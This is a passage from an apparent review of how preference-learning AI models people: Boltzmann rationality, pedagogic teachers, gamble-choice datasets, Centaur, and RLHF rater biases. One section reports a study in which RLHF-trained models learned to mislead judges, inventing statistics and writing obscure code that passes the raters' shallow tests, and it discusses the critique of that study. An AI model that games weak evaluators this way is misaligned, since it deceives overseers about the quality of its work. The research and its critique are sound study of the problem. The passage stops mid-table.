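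In simulations of people with systematic flaws, a fitted β also reduced regret when the people were short-sighted or cared mostly about the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic. The β that best fitted an optimist depended on what the optimist wanted, so a value fitted to one goal did not carry over well to another. Even a β that fits the behaviour well may leave the learner unable to tell which reward function is right. With the most short-sighted people, nearly every reward function explained the behaviour equally well.

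The user study had seven participants, who moved through a grid with coloured squares. They gave five demonstrations and answered five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The researchers made the demonstrations difficult by letting the controls slip. They fitted β to a participant's feedback on four of the reward functions and then tried to infer the fifth. The fitted β gave better results than a β of 1 for demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

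The fitted value helped most when the learner could choose which type of feedback to ask for. Demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when the person is reliable, but less informative when the person is unreliable, because someone who chooses nearly at random among many routes will often pick one that reveals little. A learner that overestimates people's skill at demonstrating will therefore ask for demonstrations when comparisons would be more informative. But the study had only seven participants and used deliberately awkward controls, so it can't show how often this matters in practice.

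Evans and colleagues and Chan and colleagues had argued for modelling people's biases explicitly. Ghosal and colleagues' results partly support them, since a learner given the exact bias often did much better than one with a fitted β. But someone has to identify the bias first. When nobody has, a fitted β is a sensible fallback, mainly because it keeps the learner's inferences from becoming overconfident. Some methods for training language models vary β from one comparison to the next. Ghosal and colleagues themselves warn against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational.

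### People who teach and people who just act

People may behave differently if they know that a machine is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal person, who just pursues the goal, from a pedagogic one, who also tries to show what the goal is. A robot can assume that it is learning from either kind of person. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it can learn more from a good teacher, but it can also mistake ordinary actions for teaching.

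In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either surface, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, then sees somebody walk on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it concludes at 2 to 1 that grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it is certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. Assuming a literal person means the robot learns less than it could have if the person was in fact teaching, while assuming a pedagogic one may make it certain of something false if the person was just walking.

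Milli and Dragan proved that the second mismatch is never better than the first, in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff:

1. Start with a literal person. The literal robot responds to such a person as well as possible, so a pedagogic robot can't do better.
2. Let the person start teaching the literal robot. Teaching means choosing actions that help this robot at least as much as before, so the result can't get worse.
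3. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

If everybody taught exactly as the model assumes, the pedagogic robot would do at least as well as the literal one, so the proof doesn't show that a literal robot is always the better choice. To see what happens with real teachers, Milli and Dragan used data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016 from 60 people. The participants walked across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants just earned points. Others knew that a learner would watch their path and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. These participants more often visited several safe colours and walked over safe tiles repeatedly.

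Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the rewards at least as accurately as the pedagogic one, although the difference was not statistically significant. This was surprising, because the pedagogic model predicted those people's behaviour better. One reason is that the pedagogic model described only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. In a simulation with this mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That explains only part of the result, so the real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

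Giving the pedagogic robot a model that allowed for a mixture of teaching and ordinary behaviour didn't make its inferences more accurate either, even though the model predicted the participants' steps far better. Better predictions of actions that already reveal the goal add little to the inference, which depends on how well the model interprets ambiguous actions. Steinhardt and Evans had warned that better prediction might not give better inference, and this experiment is an example with real people.

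### Goals that came with the instructions

Almost all the participants in these experiments pursued an assigned goal, such as delivering soup or reaching a square on a grid. Assigning the goal lets researchers check the machine's answer, but it also removes much of the difficulty, because nobody disputes that a player wants to deliver soup, while people do disagree about whether Bob really wants to smoke.

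Some of Carroll and colleagues' players did have goals of their own. They watched the agent or got in its way, and the researchers suspected that they wanted to find out how it would fail. Excluding their games was reasonable in a study of teamwork. But an assistant could not have excluded their data, and if it had assumed that they wanted to make soup, it would have been as wrong about them as about the habitual commuter.

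The tasks were also short and mostly new to the participants. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) had an unusually large group of 130 students, but each played only ten rounds of Overcooked, in 15 to 20 minutes. The 25 people in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) played 20 games with four different agents. Beginners make many mistakes that they would soon stop making, so such studies may exaggerate some errors. They may also miss habits that take years to form, such as driving the same road every morning without thinking.

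## Models trained on large records of human choice

A learning machine can fit a flexible model, such as a neural network, to a large record of people's choices and use the result as its behavioural model, instead of starting from simple rules or near-optimal reasoning. The imitation of Overcooked players was a small example. Many of the larger records consist of choices between gambles, because researchers can generate thousands of gambles and describe each one completely with a few numbers.

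### Thirteen thousand pairs of gambles

The best-known record is choices13k, which Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected from online workers for *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. It contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people per problem. *SimBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well language models simulate people, quotes one of the problems. Gamble A pays $26 with 95% probability and loses $1 otherwise. Gamble B pays $21 with 95% probability and $23 otherwise.

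A pays $24.65 on average and B pays $21.10, but somebody might choose B for at least two reasons. If losing any money feels as bad as losing $80, A is worth only 20.70 to that person. Alternatively, a 5% chance may feel like 20%, which makes A worth 20.60 and B worth 21.40. Expected utility theory allows the first explanation, because it lets people value payoffs subjectively. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed, also allows the second, because it lets people distort probabilities.

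Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, compared such theories on 9,831 of the problems. Earlier researchers had proposed particular curves for how people value money and perceive probabilities. Peterson and colleagues instead used neural networks to learn the best curves from the data, then removed the theories' restrictions step by step until a network could combine all the numbers in both gambles in any way. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose, on problems it had not seen.

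| Model | What it learns from data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | How people value payoffs | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The same, and how people perceive probabilities | 82.33% |
| Unrestricted network | Any link from the two gambles to the choice | 84.81% |

The expected utility model turns values into choice probabilities with the same exponential formula as Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann chooser with a well-fitted utility function therefore came within 3.4 percentage points of a network with almost no built-in assumptions. But this measure counts a model as right even if it gives a probability of 51% to a gamble that 95% of people chose. Peterson and colleagues relied mainly on squared error, which penalises such a prediction, and found larger differences between the models.

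The ranking also depended on the amount of data. With only as many problems as earlier experiments had used, theories written by people predicted choices better than the networks did. This is the same bias–variance trade-off that made take-the-best competitive with regression. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small data sets may have kept psychological theories simpler than human behaviour is.

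### Values that depend on the alternative

The networks improved most when they could model one gamble as affecting how people saw the other. Expected utility and prospect theory assume that people value each gamble separately and then compare the two values. Peterson and colleagues found that the value people place on a payoff depends on the other payoffs on offer, including those in the competing gamble. Letting perceived probabilities also depend on the other gamble added little improvement.

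The researchers built a model called a mixture of theories to make this result easier to interpret. It has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. It also has two ways of weighting probabilities, one accurate and one that exaggerates small chances. A network takes both gambles as input and sets how much of each to use. This model reached 84.15% accuracy, close to that of the unrestricted network, and needed less data.

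Suppose a person can either toss a coin to win $15 or lose $10, or do nothing. The toss is worth 2.50 if losses and gains count equally, so the person accepts, but −2.50 if losses count double, so the person declines. When the alternative to a gamble affects which utility function applies, the same person may appear to mind losses in one choice and not in another. A learner that assumes a single fixed reward function has to treat one of these choices as noise.

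*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from a different method, a program that searched for short formulas to fit choices13k. The program rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory, but the best formula it found was longer than either and compared the two gambles by the advantages each has over the other. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied two-player games. Their network, trained on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games, also predicted choices better than the leading theories.

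These models mostly describe the average of many people, which can hide differences between them. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixture model to individual participants, it still predicted better than prospect theory, but its squared error was only about 8% lower (0.058 compared with 0.063).

### From online workers to a laboratory

A network that predicts people's choices on new gambles from the same survey may have learned how people choose in general, or only how they choose in that survey. Ho and Griffiths expected such models to keep having difficulty generalising, because generalisation requires finding the causes of people's decisions.

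In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested this with choices13k and a set of laboratory choices by 446 people at two Israeli universities. The laboratory set has only 150 problems, so they first trained the network for that set on artificial choices generated by a psychological model. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting the share of people who chose a gamble.

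| Network trained on | Error on laboratory choices | Error on choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choices | 7 points | 17 points |
| choices13k | 14 points | 11 points |

Each network did much better on the kind of data it was trained on. This is surprising for the network trained on choices13k, because it had learned from far more problems of the same general type.

Thomas and colleagues traced much of the difference to problems in which one gamble dominated the other, meaning that it gave at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount of money and a better chance of reaching some amounts. For 95% of such problems in the laboratory, between 84% and 100% of people chose the dominating gamble. In choices13k, the range was 62% to 97%.

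They suspected that the online workers were choosing more randomly, and tested this by adding two kinds of noise to the laboratory network. The best fit to choices13k had 27.6% of the workers guessing and multiplied the log-odds of everyone else's choices by 0.62, which in the Boltzmann model is the same as reducing β by 38%. If 95% of laboratory participants choose a gamble, scaling the log-odds lowers this to 86%, and adding the guessing lowers it further to 76%.

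With this noise, the network's error on choices13k fell from 17 points to 12. This wasn't a pure test of transfer, because the researchers had fitted the two noise settings to choices13k, but two settings are too few to encode the answers to thousands of problems. The same noise raised the error on laboratory choices from 7 points to 12, so users of the model have to know whether the people they want to predict are more like the participants in choices13k or those in the laboratory.

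Suppose a system that infers preferences learns from online workers how reliably people choose, and then advises somebody who has spent a month comparing pensions. It will treat that person's decision as weak evidence of what they want, because many of the workers were barely paying attention.

### Adding psychological theory to the data

Giving a data-driven model the predictions of a psychological theory as an extra input can improve it. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that tested this. Teams received people's choices in 210 problems and had to predict choices in 60 new ones. The organisers scored each model by how many people's choices one would have to average to predict the next person's choice better than the model did.

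The winning entry, which scored 23.7, combined machine learning with BEAST, a psychological model in which people weigh the average payoffs together with a few imagined outcomes. The best entry without machine learning also relied heavily on BEAST. It came second with 22.7, and the difference was not statistically significant. The only entry that used no psychological theory scored 15.2 and came 16th out of 20.

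The choice of theory made a large difference. The researchers compared several theories on 48 of the new problems, using only choices people made before seeing any results.

| Theory | Score alone | Score as input to machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Prospect theory, with random errors | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Prospect theory, without errors | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

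The priority heuristic, a relative of take-the-best, compares gambles on one reason at a time. Its very poor score of 0.6 is partly due to its predicting that everybody will choose the same gamble. Prospect theory does almost as badly when it makes the same all-or-nothing predictions. Machine learning can correct for this by softening the predictions, but the heuristic still did worst after that correction, so on these problems it seems to contain less information about people's choices than the other theories.

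Plonsky and colleagues point out that this comparison should have put BEAST at a disadvantage, because its main assumptions concern how people react to seeing results. Its success suggests that many people don't simply accept the stated probabilities, although classical theories assume they do. They may choose as if they were drawing on experience, which can make a rare outcome seem rarer or more common than it is.

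Theory also helped when data were plentiful. Thomas and colleagues trained several models on choices13k and tested them on both sets of choices:

| Model trained on choices13k | Error on choices13k | Error on laboratory choices |
|---|---|---|
| Network without theory | 11.4 points | 13.9 points |
| Same network, first trained on BEAST's predictions | 10.0 points | 11.7 points |
| Decision trees with psychological inputs | 10.1 points | 12.0 points |

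The improvement on laboratory choices is weaker evidence than it looks, because psychologists developed BEAST using similar experiments. The improvement on choices13k doesn't have this problem. In a later version of their paper, Plonsky and colleagues call their hybrid BEAST-GB and report that it predicts better than deep learning on large data sets and generalises across experimental contexts.

### A language model trained on 160 experiments

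In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a single model intended to cover much more of human behaviour than gambles. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and every choice each participant made. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict these choices.

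The table converts their main results into the typical probability that each model assigned to what a person chose. The comparison models are specialised theories of each task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
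| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None |

The second test used a task from Centaur's training data but replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The third test added a third option to a game in which participants choose between sources of reward. The training data did not include that game with three options, but it did include similar games with more than three. These tests show that Centaur can handle moderate changes to tasks it was trained on.

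The fourth test is the most demanding because Psych-101 contained no experiments on logical reasoning. Its questions were based on the American law school admission test, which offers five answers to each. If participants also chose among five answers, a model that gave each one a probability of 20% would have scored slightly better than Centaur. The training clearly helped, but the result is weak evidence that Centaur can predict people in an entirely new domain. Binz and colleagues also report good results on six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

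A model could do well on many of these tests without following the task. Centaur predicts each choice using everything the participant has done so far. Somebody who has pressed the left button 30 times in a row will probably press it again, regardless of the instructions. The specialised models could adapt less in this way, because the researchers gave each one the same settings for all participants.

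Tests by Binz and colleagues make this explanation less likely to be complete. When Centaur played a two-option game, reading only its own earlier choices, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. Simply repeating a participant's last choice can't explain this result. In another experiment, people predicted the moves of either a human or an artificial player. Centaur, like the original participants, did much better with the human player (64% against 35%). A more direct test would keep the record of earlier choices the same but reverse the instructions, for example by telling participants to earn as little as possible. A model that follows the task should then change its predictions.

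Centaur can also help researchers find simpler models. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated as good or bad. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that participants counted good ratings and used the most reliable expert only to break ties, which amounts to tallying followed by take-the-best. This combined strategy fitted the choices better than either heuristic alone, but worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well and found that people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert had rated it good. A weighted average of the two heuristics accounted for these choices and fitted as well as Centaur.

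Even an excellent model fit is not enough to establish Binz and colleagues' conclusion that people combine heuristics and do not weigh up all the ratings. In their formulas, take-the-best gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, while tallying gives each a weight of 1. Averaging the two sets equally gives 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. A person who weighs every rating with these numbers makes exactly the same choices as one who blends the two heuristics in this way.

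### Language models overestimate people's rationality

Developers could avoid the effort of training a model on millions of choices if an ordinary language model could already predict how people behave. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested five models from 2024 on choices13k. They asked each model which gamble a person would choose, and compared its answers with people's choices and with the gamble that pays most on average.

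When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices between gambles, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the higher-paying gamble but only 0.61 with what people chose. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the higher-paying gamble. More capable models generally predicted more rational behaviour. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

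Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. The reasoning models named one gamble per problem, while the human data were the shares of people who chose it. Even if most people always preferred the higher-paying gamble, the shares would vary from problem to problem and could not correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no prediction. But the pattern was similar when Liu and colleagues asked the models to predict shares. The gap might also have been smaller with laboratory participants, who Thomas and colleagues found chose the better gamble more reliably than online workers did.

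Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were less rational, but their behavior was not much more humanlike. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.60 without reasoning and 0.64 with it. Its answers without reasoning looked like a mixture of two approaches, one that used the probabilities correctly and one that ignored them.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on inferring preferences from choices. They used an experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues in which participants ranked 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that somebody liked a particular item. Choosing one sweet over two others suggests a strong liking for it, but choosing one electric shock over two others suggests very little, because most people would rather have fewer shocks. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks.

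The two results are compatible because people also make this mistake about one another. In Jern and colleagues' experiment, a model that treated the person choosing as rational predicted the participants' inferences about sweets almost perfectly (0.98), as in the studies of inverse planning. A 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people also expect others to be less swayed by risk than they are. A language model's predictions can therefore match what people expect of one another and still be wrong about what people do.

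Liu and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this. Editing removes mistakes from books and articles, so they may show human reasoning at its best. When people rate a model's answers, they may reward what they expect of a sensible person. The researchers distinguish alignment with human expectations from alignment with human behaviour, and recommend training separate models for the two.

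*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop programme by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists a talk by Marcel Binz titled "Post-training makes language models less human-like". After a model has learned to predict text, developers post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. The talk's title fits Liu and colleagues' explanation, but the programme gives no data on the size of the effect or which behaviour it concerns.

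Newer models reason much better, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at predicting people. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on a different task. Players could press four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and then had to say which one was unusual. People succeeded in about 61% of games, as did GPT-5 mini. Longer reasoning made the models' conclusions from the evidence more like people's, but the most skilled quarter of people were still clearly better than the models at choosing which button to press next. The experiment measured how the models themselves decide, so it doesn't show whether they still overestimate how rational people are.

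To find this error, a developer who uses such a model would have to compare its predictions with what people do, for example after a road closure forces commuters to try another route. Asking people whether they agree with the assistant wouldn't reveal the error, because most of them would make the same inference.

### What a perfect forecast leaves open

Even a network that predicted every choice between gambles correctly would give only the probability of each choice, as an imitation does. Mindermann and Armstrong's proof implies that these probabilities can't settle what people want. For example, the network's predictions wouldn't show why the person turned down gamble A. If that person hates losing money, an adviser should recommend B, but if a 5% chance merely feels like 20%, the adviser should explain the odds and perhaps recommend A.

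Within prospect theory, more data can help separate a dislike of losses from a tendency to give small risks extra weight, because a dislike of losses also affects choices in which losing is likely. But if the data show that a person does give small risks extra weight, their choices would be the same whether they are mistaken about the odds or reasonably avoiding a week of worry about a 5% chance of losing.

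Naming a pattern in people's choices doesn't establish why they made them. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) lists the reasons that language models gave when they learned to predict the human choices in the choices13k dataset. These include treating all outcomes as equally likely (41 problems) and optimism (37 problems). Citing optimism may improve the prediction even if the person wasn't optimistic and took the gamble because they enjoyed the risk.

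Dominated gambles are an easier case, because choosing one is a mistake for anyone who wants more money. Researchers can use these gambles to estimate how often people make mistakes, even without knowing people's attitudes to risk. They still have to assume that people want more money, and an estimate from obvious cases may not apply to harder choices.

Even that assumption requires knowing the real stakes. The instructions that *SimBench* quotes told participants to maximise the dollars they received and promised them a bonus of 10% of the result, or nothing if it was negative. Suppose somebody could take a certain $5 or toss a coin to win $30 or lose $50. Under the stated payoffs, the toss loses $10 on average, but it adds an average of $1.50 to the person's pay ($3 half of the time and nothing otherwise), while the certain $5 adds only 50 cents. A network could learn to predict that people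 take the toss, and an assistant that knew only the stated payoffs would try to correct that choice, even though it earns people more on average.

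## Studies of the human ratings that train language models

Unlike the gambles in choices13k, a chatbot's answers don't come with stated payoffs. Developers infer how much people value each answer in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. First, people called raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Then a reward model, usually a neural network, learns to score answers in a way that explains the raters' choices. Finally, the language model learns to write answers that get high scores.

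### A formula for how raters choose

Working back from choices to scores requires a behavioural model, and RLHF normally uses this one:

$$P(\text{rater picks } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the values of the two answers and β is the rationality parameter. If A is worth 1 more than B, the rater picks A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.2.

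Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers usually give β one fixed value. The choice of value hardly matters, because a different β only rescales the scores. Using the same β for every comparison matters more, because it gives a choice by a rater who checked every claim the same weight as one by a rater who glanced at both answers and guessed.

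Raters may share a bias in addition to the random errors that the formula allows for, and these two kinds of error have very different effects. In the table, A is a short, correct answer and B is a long, flawed one. A is worth 1 more than B, and β is 1.

| How raters misjudge the answers | Share who pick A | Advantage of A that the reward model infers |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 73% | 1 |
| Half overvalue A by 1.5, half overvalue B by 1.5 | 65% | 0.62 |
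| Everyone overvalues B by 1.5 because it is long | 38% | −0.5 |

In the second row, the errors pull in opposite directions and A stays ahead. In the third, the reward model scores B higher, and a million more ratings would only reinforce that result. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction between independent errors centred on a stable preference and a lasting shift in one direction. They suspect that raters who work under stress for long periods may start to favour certain answers, such as those that offer immediate, strong emotional validation, but they have no data from raters yet.

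Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of random error by swapping some of the labels in a public set of comparisons and training two reward models on them. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy at picking the better answer by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the two answers' scores halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for the other. Accuracy doesn't reflect this narrowing because it depends only on which answer scores higher.

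Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons did far more damage than swapping them on the clearest 30%. This is worrying because one would expect raters to go by something other than quality mainly when comparisons are close.

Wu also swapped half of the labels at random, which removes all information about quality. The reward model still tended to score longer answers higher (a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels). A chatbot may therefore give long answers even if its raters did not prefer them.

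### What raters go by

Separate evidence suggests that raters use shortcuts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites three studies from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, wordy or flattering. In one, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed existing ratings and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

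Judging a message by its style can be sensible when the author is human. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that people can judge how far to trust an expert from the tone, confidence and crispness of a message, even if they know little about the subject. Whether similar signals exist for AI models is one of the agenda's open questions.

Wen and colleagues measured how well one shortcut predicted raters' verdicts. They asked ten students with Python experience to decide within ten minutes whether a program was correct. In a pilot study, the students had mostly relied on writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore predicted the students' verdicts by whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the official set. This rule correlated with the verdicts at 0.59, while actual correctness correlated with them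 at 0.49. Two students' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, so the rule predicted a student's verdict nearly as well as another student's verdict did. A heuristic modeled these raters better than the assumption that they see the true quality and sometimes make mistakes.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal the shortcut. Wu had 50 people choose between two chatbot answers in each trial and then justify their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps.

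One participant had picked an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. When the answers were swapped, the participant praised the other one, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate. Real training doesn't involve such swaps, and some participants may have noticed without objecting. The original choices could also have been good. But a justification that fits the unchosen answer so easily is weak evidence of why the person chose the original.

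### Training against a rule of thumb

A shortcut that works on ordinary answers can fail once a language model trains on the ratings it produces. Suppose that half of all programs are correct, that correct programs always pass a rater's simple tests, and that 20% of faulty ones do. A program that passes is then correct 83% of the time. If training rewards passing the tests and the share of faulty programs that pass rises to 90%, a program that passes is correct only 53% of the time. In take-the-best terms, the cue has lost its validity because the rater's own use of it changed the environment, even though the rater still applies the same tests.

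Wen and colleagues looked for this effect with real judges. Besides the programming task, they had a language model answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right. The researchers trained the story model on two rewards, one fitted to people's ratings of such arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests.

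| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that judges approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students depended even more on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58% of the official ones. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

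Later work has cast doubt on how typical this training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories off after a few hundred words. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could score arguments only on how good they sounded.

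Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The older language model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning must therefore also have contributed to the original result. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, which had seen shortened versions of about 30% of the problems.

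One version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many companies also have to shorten texts, and that real raters can't check a long source in the time they have. This fairly describes some rating work, but their 2024 paper presented the set-up as standard practice and did not mention that the stories were shortened.

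The judges' errors were real, so the experiment shows that a language model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its reward doesn't measure accuracy. The experiment is poor evidence of how often this happens in normal training. Chandna and colleagues agree that the general danger exists and say it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

A developer might not notice the problem from the reward model's own scores. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used reward models to pick the best. The model trained with half of its labels swapped picked answers that were no better than random ones, as judged by a reward model trained on clean labels. Yet the scores it gave its picks rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from.

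### Asking the same rater twice

The formula also assumes that a rater has a stable view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked this in their position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* by looking in two public datasets for raters who had scored the same or similar material more than once.

One rater gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. In the second dataset, PluriHarms, a rater's scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12%. But these figures come from only three pairs of prompts.

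The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A safety system trained on the filtered ratings would therefore learn a noticeably different standard.

Filtering out inconsistent raters might not produce a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave the question open. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and as severe as possible, so the scale itself may produce part of the link between consistency and severity. The filter would keep that rater but might remove one who weighed each case and sometimes changed their mind.

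### Whether ratings express preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that many ratings don't express preferences. They draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, for example, Philip Converse found that when people answered some political questions again months later, their two sets of answers were almost unrelated, apparently because respondents with no opinion had answered anyway.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct a preference from their values, such as honesty and kindness, when a choice comes up. In their account, people first judge each option by each value, then decide how to trade the values off in that context, and then choose. A rater may choose a blunt answer when the question is medical and a gentle one when it is about a first poem. If a reward model records only those two choices, its prediction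 of what the rater would want in a third case is a guess.

Sometimes people can't trade one value off against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom. If people split evenly, the logistic formula treats the two options as equally good. But if they were, a small payment added to one option should decide the choice, and for many people it wouldn't.

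Defenders of preference learning can reply that a preference doesn't have to exist beforehand to be informative. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and the formula gives it a size of 1.1 when β is 1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people construct from relevant considerations, but they object when the rater has no view or when the choice depends on something the language model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers.

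The defenders can also point out that statisticians already have models with a separate reliability for each rater and each question, and that RLHF has worked well in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that extra noise terms would blur the difference between a rater who has no opinion and one whose opinion depends on the wording, and that the errors they found lean in one direction. But they concede that preferences are likely to be stable in the many comparisons where quality clearly differs, and that nobody has established how much the unstable ratings affect finished models.

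Asking raters to judge the same answers twice could settle part of this dispute. When 100 raters split evenly between two answers, half may firmly prefer each one, or none may have a view. In the first case, nearly all would choose the same way a week later, while in the second, about half would switch. A single round of ratings looks the same in both cases, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters in the most widely used datasets rarely judge the same answers twice.

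### Remedies and what they assume

Researchers have proposed several ways to learn from imperfect raters. Each replaces the assumption of random error with another assumption about how people reason.

| Remedy | Assumption about raters |
|---|---|
| Remove inconsistent raters | Consistent people are better guides to what people want |
| Lower β where bias is likely | People err at random, except where another model can recognise a bias |
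| Build human distortions into training | People distort values and probabilities in known, shared ways |
| Train the raters | People can learn to choose as the formula assumes |
| Model the raters' beliefs | People choose sensibly given what they believe, which may be false |

Ghosal and colleagues had fitted a separate β to each type of feedback, such as demonstrations. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability $D$ that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the comparison then gets

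$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where θ is the threshold at which β has fallen to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and $k$ at 10, a choice that the judge considers 90% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.02, and one it considers 10% likely gets 0.98.

The judge looks at both the question and the answer the rater chose. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who answers correctly keeps a high β, even though the question misleads most people.

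Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 biases, each with an unbiased and a biased answer. In the main test, three out of four labels favoured the biased answer.

| Training | Unbiased answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
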